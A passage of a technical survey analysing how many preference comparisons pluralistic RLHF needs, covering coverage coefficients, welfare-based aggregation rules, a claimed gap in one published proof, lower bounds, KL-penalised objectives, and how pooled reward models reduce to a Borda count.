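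The coefficient C* can also depend on the dimension d, a dependence the shared representation was meant to remove. If the feature differences vary equally in all d directions and no feature vector is longer than L, each eigenvalue of Σ is at most 4L²/d, so C* is at least √d·‖φ̄(π*)‖/(2L). For d = 4,096 and an average feature vector of length L, this lower bound is 32, and a coefficient of 32 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 1,000. Averaging over varied prompts makes φ̄(π*) shorter, so the real effect may be much smaller.

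Park and colleagues define coverage without using the features directly. For a candidate reward function r, let Δ_r(a, b) be the error in the reward gap it predicts between a and b. Their coefficient is

C_r = sup over r of E[Δ_r(a, b)] / √(E[Δ_r(a′, b′)²])

or zero if this is negative. In the numerator, a comes from the target policy and b from the reference distribution, while a′ and b′ are a pair from the data. The coefficient measures how wrong a reward function can be about the target when it is nearly right about the compared pairs. If the reference is the distribution of the second response in each pair, C_r is at most the square root of the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target and its probability as a first response. When no response is more than ten times as likely under the target, C_r is at most 3.2.

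For linear rewards, C_r is at most ‖φ̄(π*) − φ̄(ref)‖_Σ⁻¹, where Σ is now the population covariance. This bound is the single-user coefficient of Zhu and colleagues with v set to the reference average. Adding a constant to a user's rewards does not change C_r, because C_r involves only reward gaps. C* does depend on the choice of origin for the features, because it uses φ̄(π*) itself.

### The published bounds

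Inserting the joint estimation error for R gives the main result of Zhong and colleagues. When n is well above d + log(N/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) ≲ C*·√((k² + dk² log d / N + log(N/δ)) / n)

For Park and colleagues, the bound under the BTL model is

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ C_r·√(c_α·(k log(𝒩N/δ)/(γ²Nn) + (k + log(N/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²))

where 𝒩 is the bracketing number, c_α is a constant that depends on α, and λ can be any positive number. (The printed theorem has 1/γ² in its first term, but the radius of the confidence set it relies on has 1/γ⁴ there.) The three theorems measure loss in different quantities, so their values of ε are not interchangeable.

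| Theorem | Aggregate | Order of aggregation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 3.4 | Nash welfare | Users' average rewards | C* |
| Zhong and colleagues, 3.8 | Average or lowest value | Users' average rewards | C* |
| Park and colleagues, 4.1 | Exponential rule, any α | Rewards for each response | C_r |

Zhong and colleagues conclude from the equal rates that the choice of welfare function mainly determines the social criterion, not the difficulty of learning. But their proof suggests that the average is easier to learn. Its loss depends only on the mean of the users' errors, and the bound on the average user's squared error is smaller by a factor of k. With a single limit on the total squared error of all users in place of the separate ellipsoids, the average would need only about a tenth of the comparisons when k = 10. The lowest-value rule would not get this reduction,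 because one badly estimated user can determine its result.

A small loss in Nash welfare can also mean a large loss for one user. Zhong and colleagues prove that their Nash policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no deterministic policy can raise one user's value by more than a fraction τ without lowering another's. With N users, their bound on τ is N times their bound on the Nash loss, because Nash welfare is the N-th root of the product of the users' values. For example, with 100 users, if the best policy's Nash welfare is 1% higher than the learned policy's, another policy might multiply one user's value by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, without lowering anyone else's.

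### A gap in the proof for aggregated rewards

At α = 0, the proof of Theorem 4.1 needs only the steps above. At any other α it must also convert errors in the users' reward gaps, which the confidence set limits, into errors in the gaps of the aggregated reward. In Appendix H.2 of the April 2024 version, Park and colleagues do this with the constant

C_α = max |(e^(αx) − e^(αy)) − (e^(αz) − e^(αw))| / (α·|(x − y) − (z − w)|)

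where x, y, z and w range over all possible rewards. One can read x − y as the true gap between two responses and z − w as the estimated gap. The proof states that C_α is finite, but it is infinite for every α other than 0.

For example, when x = 1, y = z = 0 and w = −1, both gaps equal 1, so the denominator is zero. At α = 1 the numerator is (e − 1) − (1 − 1/e), or about 1.09. Values close to these can make the ratio arbitrarily large. If rewards cannot reach 1, using the largest possible reward in place of 1 has the same effect.

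This happens because the exponential rule depends on the level of each reward, while the confidence set limits only the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0 and 1 imply the same choices as rewards of −1 and 0, but the exponentials of the first pair are farther apart. The gaps in the aggregated reward can therefore be wrong even when a user's reward gaps are exactly right.

The theorem is false under its stated assumptions, so a more careful proof would not fix it. In the previous section's example with α = −1, adding 3 to both of user 2's rewards changed the better answer from A (by 0.39) to B (by 0.82) without changing any choice probability. A policy that answers A with probability q loses 0.39(1 − q) before the shift and 0.82q after it. For every q, at least one of these losses is at least 0.26, so no method can guarantee a smaller loss in both cases, even with unlimited data.

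The example satisfies all four of the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the summary is already known and consists of two numbers that mark which response was given. Each user's reward is then a weighted sum of these numbers, the two users' weights point in different directions, and no other summary can be mistaken for the true one. Every comparison is between A and B, so the sample covariance equals the population covariance. With B as the reference, the coverage coefficient is at most 1. The theorem would therefore imply that the loss shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is impossible here. Dividing the rewards by |α| gives a similar example for any other negative α, and also reversing their signs gives one for positive α.

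Park and colleagues add that their results extend to the power means. The same problem arises there because those rules also depend on reward levels. Zhong and colleagues avoid it in their theorems by assuming that the covariance of the feature differences is invertible and that all users have the same known offset. In this example, every feature difference is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so Σ is singular and C* is infinite.

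### A possible repair

The exponential rule has a property that makes a repair possible. If no user's reward changes by more than some amount, neither does the aggregated reward:

|Agg_α(r) − Agg_α(r′)| ≤ max_i |r_i − r′_i|

To prove this, let m be the right-hand side. Adding m to every reward in r′ raises the aggregate by exactly m and makes each reward at least as large as the corresponding one in r. The aggregate never falls when a reward rises, so Agg_α(r) is at most Agg_α(r′) + m. Swapping r and r′ gives the other half of the inequality. The inequality holds for every α, including the lowest-reward limit, with no constant that depends on α. Without the logarithm, the rule can multiply errors by up to exp(|α|R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 when α = −5 and R_max = 2.

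To use the inequality, one needs bounds on errors in reward levels. Suppose we adopt the reference-response convention from the previous section, with a reference a₀(s) for each prompt whose reward counts as 0 for every user. With linear rewards,

r_i(s, a) = ⟨θ_i, φ(s, a) − φ(s, a₀(s))⟩

Each level is now a gap between two responses, so comparisons can determine it. If the reference distribution in Algorithm 4 always gives a₀(s), its reference term is zero as well. Using separate ellipsoids of radius R, the earlier argument then gives

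SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2R·C_level, where C_level = E[max_i ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a₀(s))‖_Σᵢ⁻¹]

with s drawn from ρ and a from π*. Under the conditions of Zhong and colleagues, R has the same order as before, so the repaired bound has their rate with C_level in place of C*.

The new coefficient, C_level, is more demanding than C* because it takes the norm for each prompt before averaging. Suppose two prompts are equally likely and their best responses have the features (1, 0) and (−1, 0) relative to the reference. The average feature vector is zero, so C* computed with these relative features would be zero, while C_level is 1.12 with the covariance from the earlier example. An error in the weight on brevity makes one response look too good and the other too bad by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the user's average reward. They need not cancel when the rule combines users' rewards for each response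 before averaging over prompts. The repair therefore requires comparisons from every user that link the best policy's typical responses to the reference.

For nonlinear summaries, the coefficient would have to be the largest possible ratio of two errors. The numerator is the worst user's average error in reward levels on the target's responses, and the denominator is the error on the compared pairs. In either case, the choice of reference can still determine which response wins, as in the previous section's example.

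### Solving the max-min problem

In their simulation, Zhong and colleagues choose among all the deterministic policies. With three prompts and nine responses to each, there are 9³ = 729 policies, but with 100 prompts there would be about 10⁹⁵, too many to search. Solving each prompt separately doesn't work either, because Nash welfare and the lowest value depend on the users' averages over all prompts.

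Allowing policies to randomise makes the search easier. The average features φ̄(π) are then linear in the policy's probabilities, and each user's lower bound is concave in those probabilities. Applying any of the three welfare functions to these bounds gives another concave function, which a standard solver can maximise for a modest number of prompts and responses. The loss bound also holds for randomised policies, because its derivation doesn't assume that policies are deterministic, but the loss is now measured against the best randomised policy.

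A language model has too many possible responses for this, and its output is not a linear function of its parameters. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They cite approximations such as Conservative Q-Learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. They also argue that penalising a policy for moving away from the starting model serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. However, this penalty does not depend on a confidence set, so the bounds above do not directly apply to it.

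Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, address the nonlinear rule itself. They object that the approach of Zhong and colleagues is computationally expensive and requires retraining the policy whenever the rule changes. Their own method is for models with several objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, and they treat users with different rewards as a special case. It replaces the search for the highest welfare with a search for a policy that reaches a target set:

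{ z ≥ 0 : (∑_i w_i z_i^p)^(1/p) ≥ c }

The vector z lists the users' values, the weights w_i add up to 1, and c is the required level of welfare. The method looks for the policy whose vector of values, after a penalty for straying from the starting model, is closest to the set of vectors that meet this requirement. For p ≤ 1 the set is convex, and the method can reduce the distance to it in a given direction by maximising a weighted sum of the users' rewards. The nonlinear problem therefore becomes a series of linear ones.

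For example, ignoring the penalty, suppose answer A gives two users rewards of (1, 0), answer C gives them (0, 1), and the target is at least 0.5 for each user. A policy that always answers A has values (1, 0), and the nearest point in the target set is (1, 0.5). Only user 2 falls short, so the next linear problem puts all the weight on user 2, and its solution is to always answer C. Mixing the two policies equally gives (0.5, 0.5), which meets the target.

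The linear problems can be very cheap to solve. With the penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum gives each response a probability proportional to

∏_i π_i(a | s)^(w_i)

where π_i is the best policy for user i alone. Once those policies exist, Xiong and Singh can change the rule with almost no further training. But they need a separate policy for every user, which is what a single policy was supposed to avoid. The shortcut therefore suits a handful of stakeholder groups better than a thousand individuals.

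The method also depends on the choice of c, which people must supply or tune. The closest policy is guaranteed to be optimal if c equals c*, the highest welfare that any policy can reach. For the lowest-value rule, Xiong and Singh prove that if c differs from c* by a small amount, the policy's lowest value is at least c* − (√N + 1)·|c* − c|. With 100 users, an error of 0.05 in c could leave the policy's lowest value as much as 0.55 below c*. Xiong and Singh fix the zero points by assuming a known base policy that has the same expected value under every reward function, much as the repair above uses a reference response.

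## How many comparisons are needed

For the main result of Zhong and colleagues, the formula n = C²X/ε² from the first section becomes

n = C²·(k² + dk² log d / N + log(N/δ)) / ε²

where C is the coverage coefficient, written C* in the previous section. Take d = 4,096, k = 10, N = 10,000, C = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and set the unspecified constant to 1. The three terms in the bracket are then 100, 341 and 12. Multiplying their sum by C²/ε² = 2,500 gives about 1.13 million comparisons per user, or 11.3 billion in total. Someone who answered one question a minute, day and night, would need more than two years.

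The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Comparisons per user | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 million | 1 |
| ε from 0.1 to 0.05 | 4.5 million | 4 |
| Coverage coefficient from 5 to 10 | 4.5 million | 4 |
| k from 10 to 20 | 4.4 million | 3.9 |
| N from 10,000 to 1,000 | 8.8 million | 7.8 |
| N from 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.37 million | 0.33 |
| δ from 0.05 to 0.001 | 1.14 million | 1.01 |
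| Largest reward difference from 2 to 4 | 40 million | 35 |

The last row comes from the factor 1/γ² contained in the constant. One term in the bound of Park and colleagues has a factor of 1/γ⁴ and would grow about 1,250 times. Greater certainty requires almost no extra comparisons, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

As the number of users grows, each user needs to answer fewer questions, but the total rises from 8.8 billion for 1,000 users to 11.3 billion for 10,000 and 37 billion for 100,000.

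These figures are too sensitive to the constant factor, which we set to 1, to serve as labelling budgets. In the explicit single-user bound, that factor is 1/γ², which is about 91 when rewards differ by at most 2. If the joint bound had the same factor, the worked case would require 103 million comparisons per user. The large-sample approximation gives a much smaller number. With p(1 − p) around 0.2, the standard error of one user's estimated value for one fixed policy is C/√(0.2n), which falls to 0.1 at 12,500 comparisons. Finding the best of many policies takes more than that, but the true requirement could be almost anywhere between 12,500 and 103 million.

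The count assumes that every user answers the same number of questions. When they don't, Zhong and colleagues replace n with the smallest number that any user answered. The bound remains valid but can be very loose. If 9,999 users answer 1,000 questions each and one user answers 10, the bound treats everybody as if they had answered 10. Under the plain average, the variance of a user's independent error is inversely proportional to the number of questions they answered, so the harmonic mean of those numbers, 990 here, is a better summary. Under the lowest-value rule, 10 may be the right figure if the user who answered 10 is the worst off. Dropping that user would improve the bound, but the policy would then ignore their preferences.

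### Lower bounds

An upper bound can be high because the problem is hard or because the proof is loose. To find out which, one needs a lower bound, which shows that every possible method loses at least some amount on at least one problem in a given family. Theorem 3.5 of Zhong and colleagues, for Nash welfare, and Theorem 4.2 of Park and colleagues, for the exponential rule at any finite α, both put this amount at the order of

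C·√(k/n)

for k above 6, C of at least 2 and n of at least the order of kC². With the constant set to 1, the worked case would require 25,000 comparisons per user, 45 times fewer than the upper bound.

Both papers adapt a construction by Zhu and colleagues. It has k/3 equally likely prompts with three responses each: a familiar one, a rare one and a reference whose features are all zero. Every comparison is against the reference, and only a share 2/C² of the comparisons involve the rare response. The familiar response is worth 1/k + Δ. The rare response is worth either 1/k or 1/k + 2Δ, so it is either worse or better than the familiar one by Δ, and the answer can differ from prompt to prompt. (Park and colleagues print the share as 2C² in this notation, which is greater than 1.)

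The proof sets Δ = C·√(k/(3n)), which is just small enough to be hard to detect. Each prompt has m = 6n/(kC²) comparisons that involve the rare response. Near a tie, a reward gap estimated from m comparisons has a standard error of 2/√m. The two possible rewards differ by 2Δ = 2.8/√m, or 1.4 standard errors. By a normal approximation, even the best method picks the wrong response on about 24% of prompts, and each mistake adds Δ to the loss, so the expected loss is about 0.14·C·√(k/n). Using 0.14 instead of 1 as the constant reduces the 25,000 comparisons to about 500.

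When there are very many users, the term with d in the upper bound becomes negligible, and the bound is of order C·k/√n, apart from the logarithm. This is √k times the lower bound, which means k times as many comparisons. The extra factor comes from the Davis-Kahan step in the section on sharing data, and both papers leave open whether it can be removed for linear summaries. Park and colleagues describe their algorithm as near-optimal for general summaries if log 𝒩 is small enough. But 𝒩 also depends on the users' own weights, k for each of N users, so log 𝒩 is at least of order Nk. The term k log 𝒩/(Nn) is then at least of order k²/n, so the gap remains.

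The upper and lower bounds also apply to different problems. The upper bound assumes that users' tastes cover all k directions, whereas Zhong and colleagues prove their lower bound using a hard case with N identical users. Their lower bound therefore doesn't rule out a faster rate for users with diverse tastes.

### From one user to the aggregate

The construction concerns a single user, and extending it to N users is the weakest step in both proofs. Zhong and colleagues give all N users the same reward function and the same dataset, including the individual answers. Nash welfare, the average value and the lowest value then all equal the single user's value, so the single-user bound applies to all three. But the learner has only n distinct comparisons instead of Nn. They state that they copy the data only for this proof and that users' datasets are independent elsewhere in the paper. If identical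 users answered independently, a method could pool their answers, and the same construction would give a bound of only C·√(k/(Nn)). With 10,000 users, the requirement would fall from 25,000 comparisons per user to 2.5.

Park and colleagues argue that the aggregate loss is at least on the order of the sum of the users' losses, ∑_i (r_i(π*) − r_i(π̂)), and then apply the single-user bound to each term. Applying the bound this way requires one policy to be bad for every user at once. When users disagree, the policy that is best for the aggregate is not best for every user, so some terms can be negative. If all users have the same rewards, the terms have the same sign, but a method can then pool independent answers again. The proof therefore doesn't establish the stated rate for independent data.

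If the single reward is the average of the users' rewards, the stated rate appears too pessimistic. Suppose 100 users, all nearly indifferent between A and B, each compare them 400 times. The standard error of each user's fitted reward gap is 0.1. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the average gap is 0.1/√100 = 0.01. By the same reasoning, the loss for known features and large n should be of order C·√(k/(Nn)). That would contradict a lower bound of order C·√(k/n) with a constant that doesn't depend on N.

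Averaging over users does not cancel every error. An error in the shared summary affects many users in the same way. Maximum-likelihood fits also tend to exaggerate weights when a user has answered few questions, and averaging over users with similar tastes does not remove this bias.

The published upper bound for the average does not account for cancellation between users' errors, because it uses the mean of their absolute values. The separate ellipsoids also allow every user's error to be unfavourable at once. A confidence set around the average weights, (1/N)∑_i θ_i, would avoid this.

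The **lowest value** among the users can depend on a single user. If one of the 100 users is clearly worse off than the rest, the error in the lowest value is the error in that user's estimate, typically 0.1, and adding more users doesn't reduce it. If all 100 are equally well off, the lowest of their estimates is typically about 0.25 below the true value.

For this rule, a small change to the construction gives a valid lower bound with independent data. User 1 has the hard problem, and all other users have known rewards of 0 for the reference and 1/k + 2Δ for each of the other two responses. No response gives user 1 more than it gives anyone else, so the lowest value of every policy is user 1's value. The other users' answers contain no information about user 1's rewards, so the single-user bound applies unchanged. Every method therefore loses on the order of C·√(k/n) on some problem of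 this kind. The argument works whether one aggregates rewards or values.

Some rules fall between the average and the lowest reward. In one of them, the exponential aggregate, a small error in user i's reward changes the result in proportion to a weight, exp(α r_i) divided by the sum of exp(α r_j) over all users j. Suppose 99 users get a reward of 2 and one gets 0. The worse-off user's weight is 1% under the average, 7% at α = −1 and 99.6% at α = −5. Errors therefore still cancel fairly well at α = −1, but at α = −5 the rule behaves almost like the lowest reward. Under Nash welfare, the weights are proportional to 1/v_i, so errors cancel unless some user's value v_i is close to zero.

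In the next table, X stands for the bracket in the formula for n.

| Rule | Upper bound | Lower bound with independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | C·√(X/n), without cancellation | Rate of √(k/n) not established, and probably too high for large N |
| Nash welfare | C·√(X/n), times a factor for the range of values | Not established; the published proof copies one dataset |
| Lowest value | C·√(X/n) | C·√(k/n), by the argument above |
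| Exponential, finite α other than 0 | Published theorem fails unless a convention fixes the zero points | Published proof is incomplete |

### More users or more comparisons per user

Suppose a developer can afford T comparisons in total and has to choose N and n so that Nn = T. The bound of Zhong and colleagues becomes

C·√((Nk² + dk² log d + N log(N/δ)) / T)

This rises with N, so a smaller panel is always better by this measure, as long as it is diverse enough for the theorem to apply. That is because the measure covers only the loss for people on the panel.

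A panel drawn at random from a larger population may not represent that population well. Suppose one policy replaces another, and let τ be the standard deviation of people's gains across the population. The average gain on a panel of N users then has a standard error of τ/√N, even if the developer knows every panel member's rewards exactly. The table uses τ = 1 and the 11.3 billion comparisons from the worked case.

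| Users | Comparisons per user | Bound on loss for the panel | Standard error from sampling users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 113 million | 0.087 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 million | 0.088 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 1.13 million | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 113,000 | 0.181 | 0.003 |

A few thousand users looks like a good compromise in the table, but the table exaggerates the importance of noise in people's answers because the third column gives a worst-case bound and the fourth gives a typical error.

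Using typical errors for both shifts the balance towards more users. For a single pair of responses that are nearly tied for most people, the estimated average gap has a variance of about

(τ² + 4/n)/N = (nτ² + 4)/T

With T = 10,000 and τ = 1, the standard error is 0.32 for 10 users with 1,000 comparisons each, 0.10 for 100 users with 100 each, and 0.037 for 1,000 users with 10 each. If recruiting a user costs as much as c comparisons, the best number of comparisons per user is 2√c/τ, which is 10 when c = 25 and τ = 1. These figures are for one reward gap and ignore the bias of individual fits, which becomes serious when n is small. A user with k weights needs considerably more than k comparisons, and the theorems above require far more than d.

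The lowest-value rule needs both enough users and enough comparisons from each. It can't protect a group that has no members in the sample. If a group makes up 1% of the population, it takes 299 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. That member must then make enough comparisons for an accurate individual estimate, since other users' answers can't average out the error. When the relevant groups are known, recruiting from each of them requires fewer users, and each group can be treated as one user with several annotators. With 20 groups, a million comparisons would allow 50,000 per group. This also makes the rule's target clearer, because the lowest value in a random sample of individuals tends to fall as the sample grows.

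### What a KL penalty changes

So far the policy has been free to move any distance from the starting model. In practice developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's response probabilities differ from those of the starting model π₀:

J_KL(π) = E[r(s, a)] − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π₀)

A larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | s)·exp(η r(s, a)).

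With this objective, the number of comparisons can grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and pessimism becomes unnecessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove this for a single reward function with values between 0 and 1. They assume that the true function belongs to a finite list of M candidates. The greedy policy then loses at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

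n ≥ 6η·exp(2η + 1)·C_ref·log(M/δ)/ε

Here C_ref is the largest ratio of a response pair's probability under the starting model to its frequency in the data. It is 1 if the two match for every pair. Earlier analyses used pessimism to reach the 1/ε rate.

The penalty makes pessimism unnecessary because it limits how far the policy can move from the starting model. Any candidate for the best policy gives a response at most exp(η) times its probability under the starting model. So if an overestimated response is rare in the data, the policy can't make it likely, provided it is also rare under the starting model.

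The faster rate comes from the KL penalty in the objective. With the penalty, the loss of a policy π̂ is exactly KL(π̂ ‖ π*)/η, which is roughly proportional to the squared error in the rewards. Suppose A is better than B by 0.1, but the fitted rewards rate B higher by 0.1. Without a penalty, the greedy policy answers B and loses 0.1. With η = 1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give either response, the penalized policy answers A 47.5% of the time instead of the optimal 52.5% and loses 0.005. Halving both the true and fitted gaps halves the greedy policy's loss to 0.05 but cuts the penalized policy's loss by a factor of four, to 0.00125. Because the squared error in the rewards shrinks as 1/n, the penalized policy's loss does too.

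The faster rate is useful only when the penalty is fairly strong. Raising η from 1 to 5 weakens the penalty and multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 15,000. The loss also includes the penalty, so a small loss doesn't mean that the policy is close to the highest possible reward. If the best response has a probability of 10% under the starting model, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 from that model. Keeping the penalty on that policy to at most 0.1 requires an η of at least 23, which makes exp(2η + 1) greater than 10²⁰.

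Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, in which the learner collected comparisons as it went. The greedy method converged about as fast as methods that favour uncertain responses, but its accumulated loss was slightly higher.

#### Penalties with several users

Some work goes beyond a single reward. The result for the worst-off group in *SharedRep-RLHF* includes a KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues say that their results extend to a KL penalty, but they give no theorem, and their proposed extension adds a KL term to the loss instead of improving the rate. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) learn from separate comparisons of reward and cost, and maximise the reward, minus a KL penalty, subject to a limit on the expected cost. This could be applied to two users by treating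 the second user's shortfall from a fixed level as the cost. That would protect the second user with a threshold, which again depends on a zero point, but it isn't a general rule for combining N rewards.

The argument for the 1/ε rate does extend to any rule that combines the users' rewards response by response. Let f be the true aggregated reward and f̂ the fitted one, and suppose that the values of both lie in the same interval of width w. The greedy policy for f̂ then satisfies

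loss ≤ (η/2)·exp(ηw)·E[(f̂(s, a) − f(s, a))²], where s comes from ρ and a from π₀

This follows from writing the KL divergence as an integral of the variance of f̂ − f under policies between π̂ and π*. None of these policies gives any response more than exp(ηw) times its probability under π₀. The bound involves the squared error, so the loss shrinks as 1/n if the comparisons cover the starting model's responses. Unless the rewards are aggregated by averaging, f̂ can approach f only if a convention fixes the zero point of each user's reward.

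The argument can fail when the lowest-value rule applies to users' averages. Suppose answer A gives two users rewards of (1, 0), answer C gives them (0, 1), the starting model produces each answer half the time, and η = 1. The best policy keeps the even split, and each user averages 0.5. If the fit estimates user 1's reward for A as 0.8 instead of 1, the greedy policy compensates by answering A 55.6% of the time. User 2's average falls to 0.444, and the loss, including the penalty, is 0.062. If the estimate is 0.9, the loss is 0.028. Halving the error only about halves the loss, so the greedy policy still needs a number of comparisons that grows as 1/ε².

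## What is lost when comparisons are not linked to users

All the bounds so far require a record of who made each comparison. Ordinary RLHF instead fits one BTL model to everyone's comparisons. If users have different reward functions, that model can rank responses differently from the users' average reward, even with unlimited data.

### What the pooled model estimates

Suppose three users compare A and B. User 1's reward is 6 higher for A than for B, while users 2 and 3 each have a reward 1.5 lower for A. A's reward is therefore higher by 1 on average. Under the BTL model, the three users pick A with probabilities 0.998, 0.182 and 0.182. If they answer equally often, A wins 45.4% of the pooled comparisons. A single reward model fitted to this percentage estimates the reward gap as log(0.454/0.546) = −0.18, and so ranks B above A.

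Collecting more pooled comparisons makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A, the right answer, wins a majority by luck about 15% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only about 0.2% of the time with 1,000.

This happens because σ flattens out for large gaps. If user 1's gap were 600 instead of 6, A's share would rise only from 45.4% to 45.5%. *The Sign Estimator* describes a population in which 70% of users prefer one response by 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by some larger amount. The pooled model picks the majority's response however large that amount is, so the average reward it can lose has no limit.

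*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on the pooled comparisons mentions the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but greatly disadvantages the students who need the information.

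For linear rewards, *The Sign Estimator* works out how much each user counts. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights point in the direction of ∑_i w_i θ_i, where w_i is the average of p(1 − p) over user i's answers. People with strong preferences answer predictably, which makes their w_i small. Take two users whose reward gaps have standard deviations of 1 and 6. In a plain average the second would pull six times as hard as the first, but in the pooled fit they pull less than twice as hard. (The paper concludes that users with extremely strong preferences drop out altogether. But w_i shrinks only in proportion to 1/‖θ_i‖, so w_i θ_i levels off at a fixed length.)

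### The Borda count

With more than two responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled model ranks them by their Borda count. In an election under this rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point from that voter for every rival ranked lower. The equivalent for pairwise comparisons is a response's average chance of winning:

BC(a) = (1/M) ∑_b p̄(a, b)

Here M is the number of responses and p̄(a, b) is the share of all users' answers that favour a over b, with p̄(a, a) = 1/2. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any value. To see why it holds, set the slope of the loss to zero. For every response a,

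∑_b σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = ∑_b p̄(a, b)

The left side is the same increasing function of r̂(a) for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher fitted reward. (The paper adds a small ridge penalty, which doesn't change the order.)

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths.

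| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

The pooled model ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average. The lowest-reward rule also ranks it first, but this agreement is a coincidence. If type 3's reward for the medium summary falls from 1 to 0.9, the pooled model ranks it last, while the lowest-reward rule still ranks it first.

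A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses it is compared with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common user types have rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) for responses A, B and C, so B has the highest average. The pooled model ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the sampled responses and A first if C makes up 4%. Shirali and colleagues also estimated the rewards of political groups from their answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Sampling the options in different proportions would change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136.

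Pooling gives the right order under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this when users' deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each. *The Sign Estimator* assumes only that users' gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap, in which case the majority always prefers the response with the higher average reward. Its method fits weights to agree with as many individual choices as possible. In a test on 200 simulated personas, it reduced the angle between the fitted and true average weights from 63° with ordinary pooling to 41°. In the three-user example, however, the deviations (+5, −2.5 and −2.5) are not symmetric, and this method would also choose B.

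No method can get every such case right from unlinked comparisons. Three users who all preferred B by 0.18 would also pick A 45.4% of the time. The data would look the same as in the example, but B would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm recovers the order of average rewards in every population, even with unlimited unlinked comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice.

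### How much average reward is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio. In their model, each user has utilities u between 0 and 1 and picks a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), so β is the largest possible reward difference in BTL units. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average utility any policy can reach to the average utility of the method's policy. The three-user example fits this model with β = 6. User 1 has utility 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other two users have utility 0 for A and 0.25 for B. Choosing B instead of A halves the average utility from 1/3 to 1/6.

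If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

To prove this, they let a small share q of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at a small amount h. They set q so that the special response wins exactly half of its comparisons:

q(σ(β) − 1/2) = (1 − q)(σ(βh) − 1/2)

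Every pair of responses now ties, so a method can only guess which response is special, and it will usually guess wrong when there are many. When h is small, the right side is about (1 − q)βh/4. The special response's average utility, q, is then D(β) times the average utility of any other response, (1 − q)h.

Without a KL limit, the pooled model's distortion is at most D(β)².

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for pooling |
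|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 3.01 | 9.09 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It does not use a reward model and instead looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. It still chooses B in the three-user example, because B wins the vote.

Pooling can do far worse when the policy has to stay close to a starting model. Suppose β = 6 and nearly all comparisons involve a response C, which 99.1% of users value at 1. These users also value A at 1/6 and B at 0, while the other 0.9% value only B. A and B both lose to C almost every time, but B loses slightly less often, so the pooled model ranks B above A. If the starting model almost never answers C, the policy has to choose between A and B. It picks B, even though A's average utility is about 18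 times as high. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with β. Their construction needs the compared responses to look very different from the starting model's responses, and they leave open how bad pooling can be when the two match.

These ratios also depend on where zero utility is set. Adding 1 to every utility would lower the ratio in the three-user example from 2 to about 1.14.

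### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examine what a particular group loses from pooling. They define the diversity of two groups as the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of picking the first one. In the example, it is 0.815 for users 1 and 2.

Let q_u be group u's share of the comparisons, and let L be the greatest length of a feature vector. Assuming linear rewards and a pooled model that exactly reproduces the population's average choice probabilities, they prove that

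‖θ_pool − θ_u‖ ≥ m_u(1 − q_u)/(4L)

The quantity m_u is group u's distance from a chosen reference group, minus the largest distance of any other group from that reference group. The bound applies when m_u is positive. With two groups, m_u is their diversity. The assumption about the pooled model is restrictive, because a mixture of different BTL models is usually not a BTL model.

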